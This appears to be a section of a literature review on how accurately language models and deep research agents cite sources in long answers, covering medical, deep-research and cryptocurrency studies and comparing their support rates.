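Systems that cite while writing produced more correct citations for single claims than systems that cite afterwards, but scored only half as many points on ALCE. This suggests that the better design for single claims may not be better for longer answers. The evidence is limited because the two groups of systems also differed in other ways.

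The measures are also hard to interpret. Saxena and colleagues define coverage and recall in almost the same words. But if recall on FEVER were 27%, correctness could be at most

2 × 0.27 / (1 + 0.27) = 43%,

even with perfect precision, and they report 94%. The two measures must therefore differ in some way that the definitions don't explain.

The best order of the steps seems to depend on the task, but retrieval helped with both single claims and longer answers. For systems that cited while writing, it raised correctness on FEVER from 27% to 77% and coverage on LongBench-Cite from 11% to 58%. In the earlier results on short answers, a better search program also made a large difference.

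### Long answers from recent systems

Medical answers often contain several statements that a reader may act on. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, tested seven language models on 800 medical questions and checked 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of responses were not fully supported. Doctors' independent assessments backed up these findings.

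The two figures for GPT-4o describe the same responses, but one is a share of statements and the other is a share of whole responses. If every response had five statements, and each statement had an independent 70% chance of being supported, only about 17% of the responses (0.7⁵) would be fully supported. The actual share was over half, so the unsupported statements were probably concentrated in some of the responses. A patient couldn't use either percentage alone to judge how likely the next answer is to contain a problem.

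*Generating Medical Errors*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes an earlier round of this work, which covered five models. Four of them often gave web addresses that didn't exist. The fifth searched the web before writing and did not have this problem. Search can prevent invented sources, but the GPT-4o results show that a real page may still not support the statement it is cited for.

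Deep research agents, which run many searches and then write a report with citations, have a similar weakness. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models as such agents. For each citation, they checked whether the link worked, whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence citing it, and whether it supported the facts in that sentence. A language model made the last two judgements.

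| Model | Link works | Same topic | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

These agents were good at finding relevant pages, but often cited them for facts the pages did not support. The results may come from a smaller sample than the 130 questions the paper describes. One model produced a report with valid citations for 83.3% of questions, and another did so for 96.7%. Neither share is possible with 130 questions, but all the reported shares are possible with 30.

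The scoring may also exaggerate the problem. If a sentence combines facts from two pages and cites both, it can fail when paired with each page separately, because neither page contains everything. AIS accepts such joint support, and Liu and colleagues allow for it by judging a sentence's citations together. The program also assigns a citation at the end of a passage to all the preceding sentences that have no citation, though the citation may not have been meant to cover all of them.

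When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of pairs with supported facts fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. They think the agents had too much information to combine accurately. That is plausible, and the agents' behavior resembles that of the 2022 system that read 50 passages but cited only the first. But an agent that reads more pages may also write more sentences that depend on several of them, and the scoring would count those sentences as failures even if their citations were complete.

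In *CryptoAnalystBench*, Eswaran, Golev and colleagues (2026) checked five models' long answers to 198 questions about cryptocurrency. They split the answers into claims and applied a more lenient test, comparing each claim with everything the system had retrieved, whether or not the answer cited it. Between 1.2% and 5.5% of claims had no support in that material. Another 23% to 33% were not stated there but followed from it by simple reasoning or by combining figures. Such claims may need several citations, as the total running time of a film trilogy does.

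Between 87% and 97% of the claims had a citation, but Eswaran and colleagues did not test whether the cited source was the right one. Both studies tested GPT-5.2. In one, 1.6% of its claims had no support in any retrieved source, and in the other, 41.2% of its sentence-citation pairs failed. The studies used different questions and judges, so the gap can't be measured precisely, but it would make sense if the model seldom invented facts and often cited the wrong page for them.

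| Study | Unit | Evidence checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 2023 | Sentence | All the pages it cites | 51.5% fully supported |
| Wu and colleagues, 2025, GPT-4o with search | Statement | Sources given in the response | About 70% supported |
| Wu and colleagues, 2025, GPT-4o with search | Whole response | Sources given in the response | Just over half fully supported |
| Onweller and colleagues, 2026 | Sentence and one citation | The cited page | 24% to 77% supported |
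| Eswaran and colleagues, 2026 | Claim | Everything retrieved | 1.2% to 5.5% unsupported |

These figures don't establish a trend, because the 51.5% from 2023 is based on sentences in replies to all kinds of queries, while the roughly 70% from 2025 is based on smaller statements in medical answers. Measuring how much long-form attribution has improved would require running the 2023 queries on current systems and scoring the replies in the same way.

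### Which parts carried over

The support test needed little change. Liu and colleagues asked annotators the "According to" question that Rashkin and colleagues devised, but told them to read the whole reply first, because a sentence might depend on an earlier one. With that context, pairs of annotators agreed 82% of the time on whether the citations supported a sentence.

Retrieval and post-hoc search also carried over, as long as a program could treat each sentence as a separate answer. The attention heads chosen on short answers found evidence for summary sentences, and even ordinary keyword search often did too. These results support the hypothesis for the task in Attributed QA, finding a passage for a given piece of text.

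Long texts required new work on splitting a reply into statements, deciding which of them need evidence, and citing every necessary source. The last of these was needed because the original task gave no credit for a second citation. *RARR* was already revising longer passages to fit the evidence in 2022, but researchers are still developing ways to do this reliably. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* argues that existing approaches still don't adequately check, trace and correct each claim in a long medical answer, and proposes doing so one atomic fact at a time.
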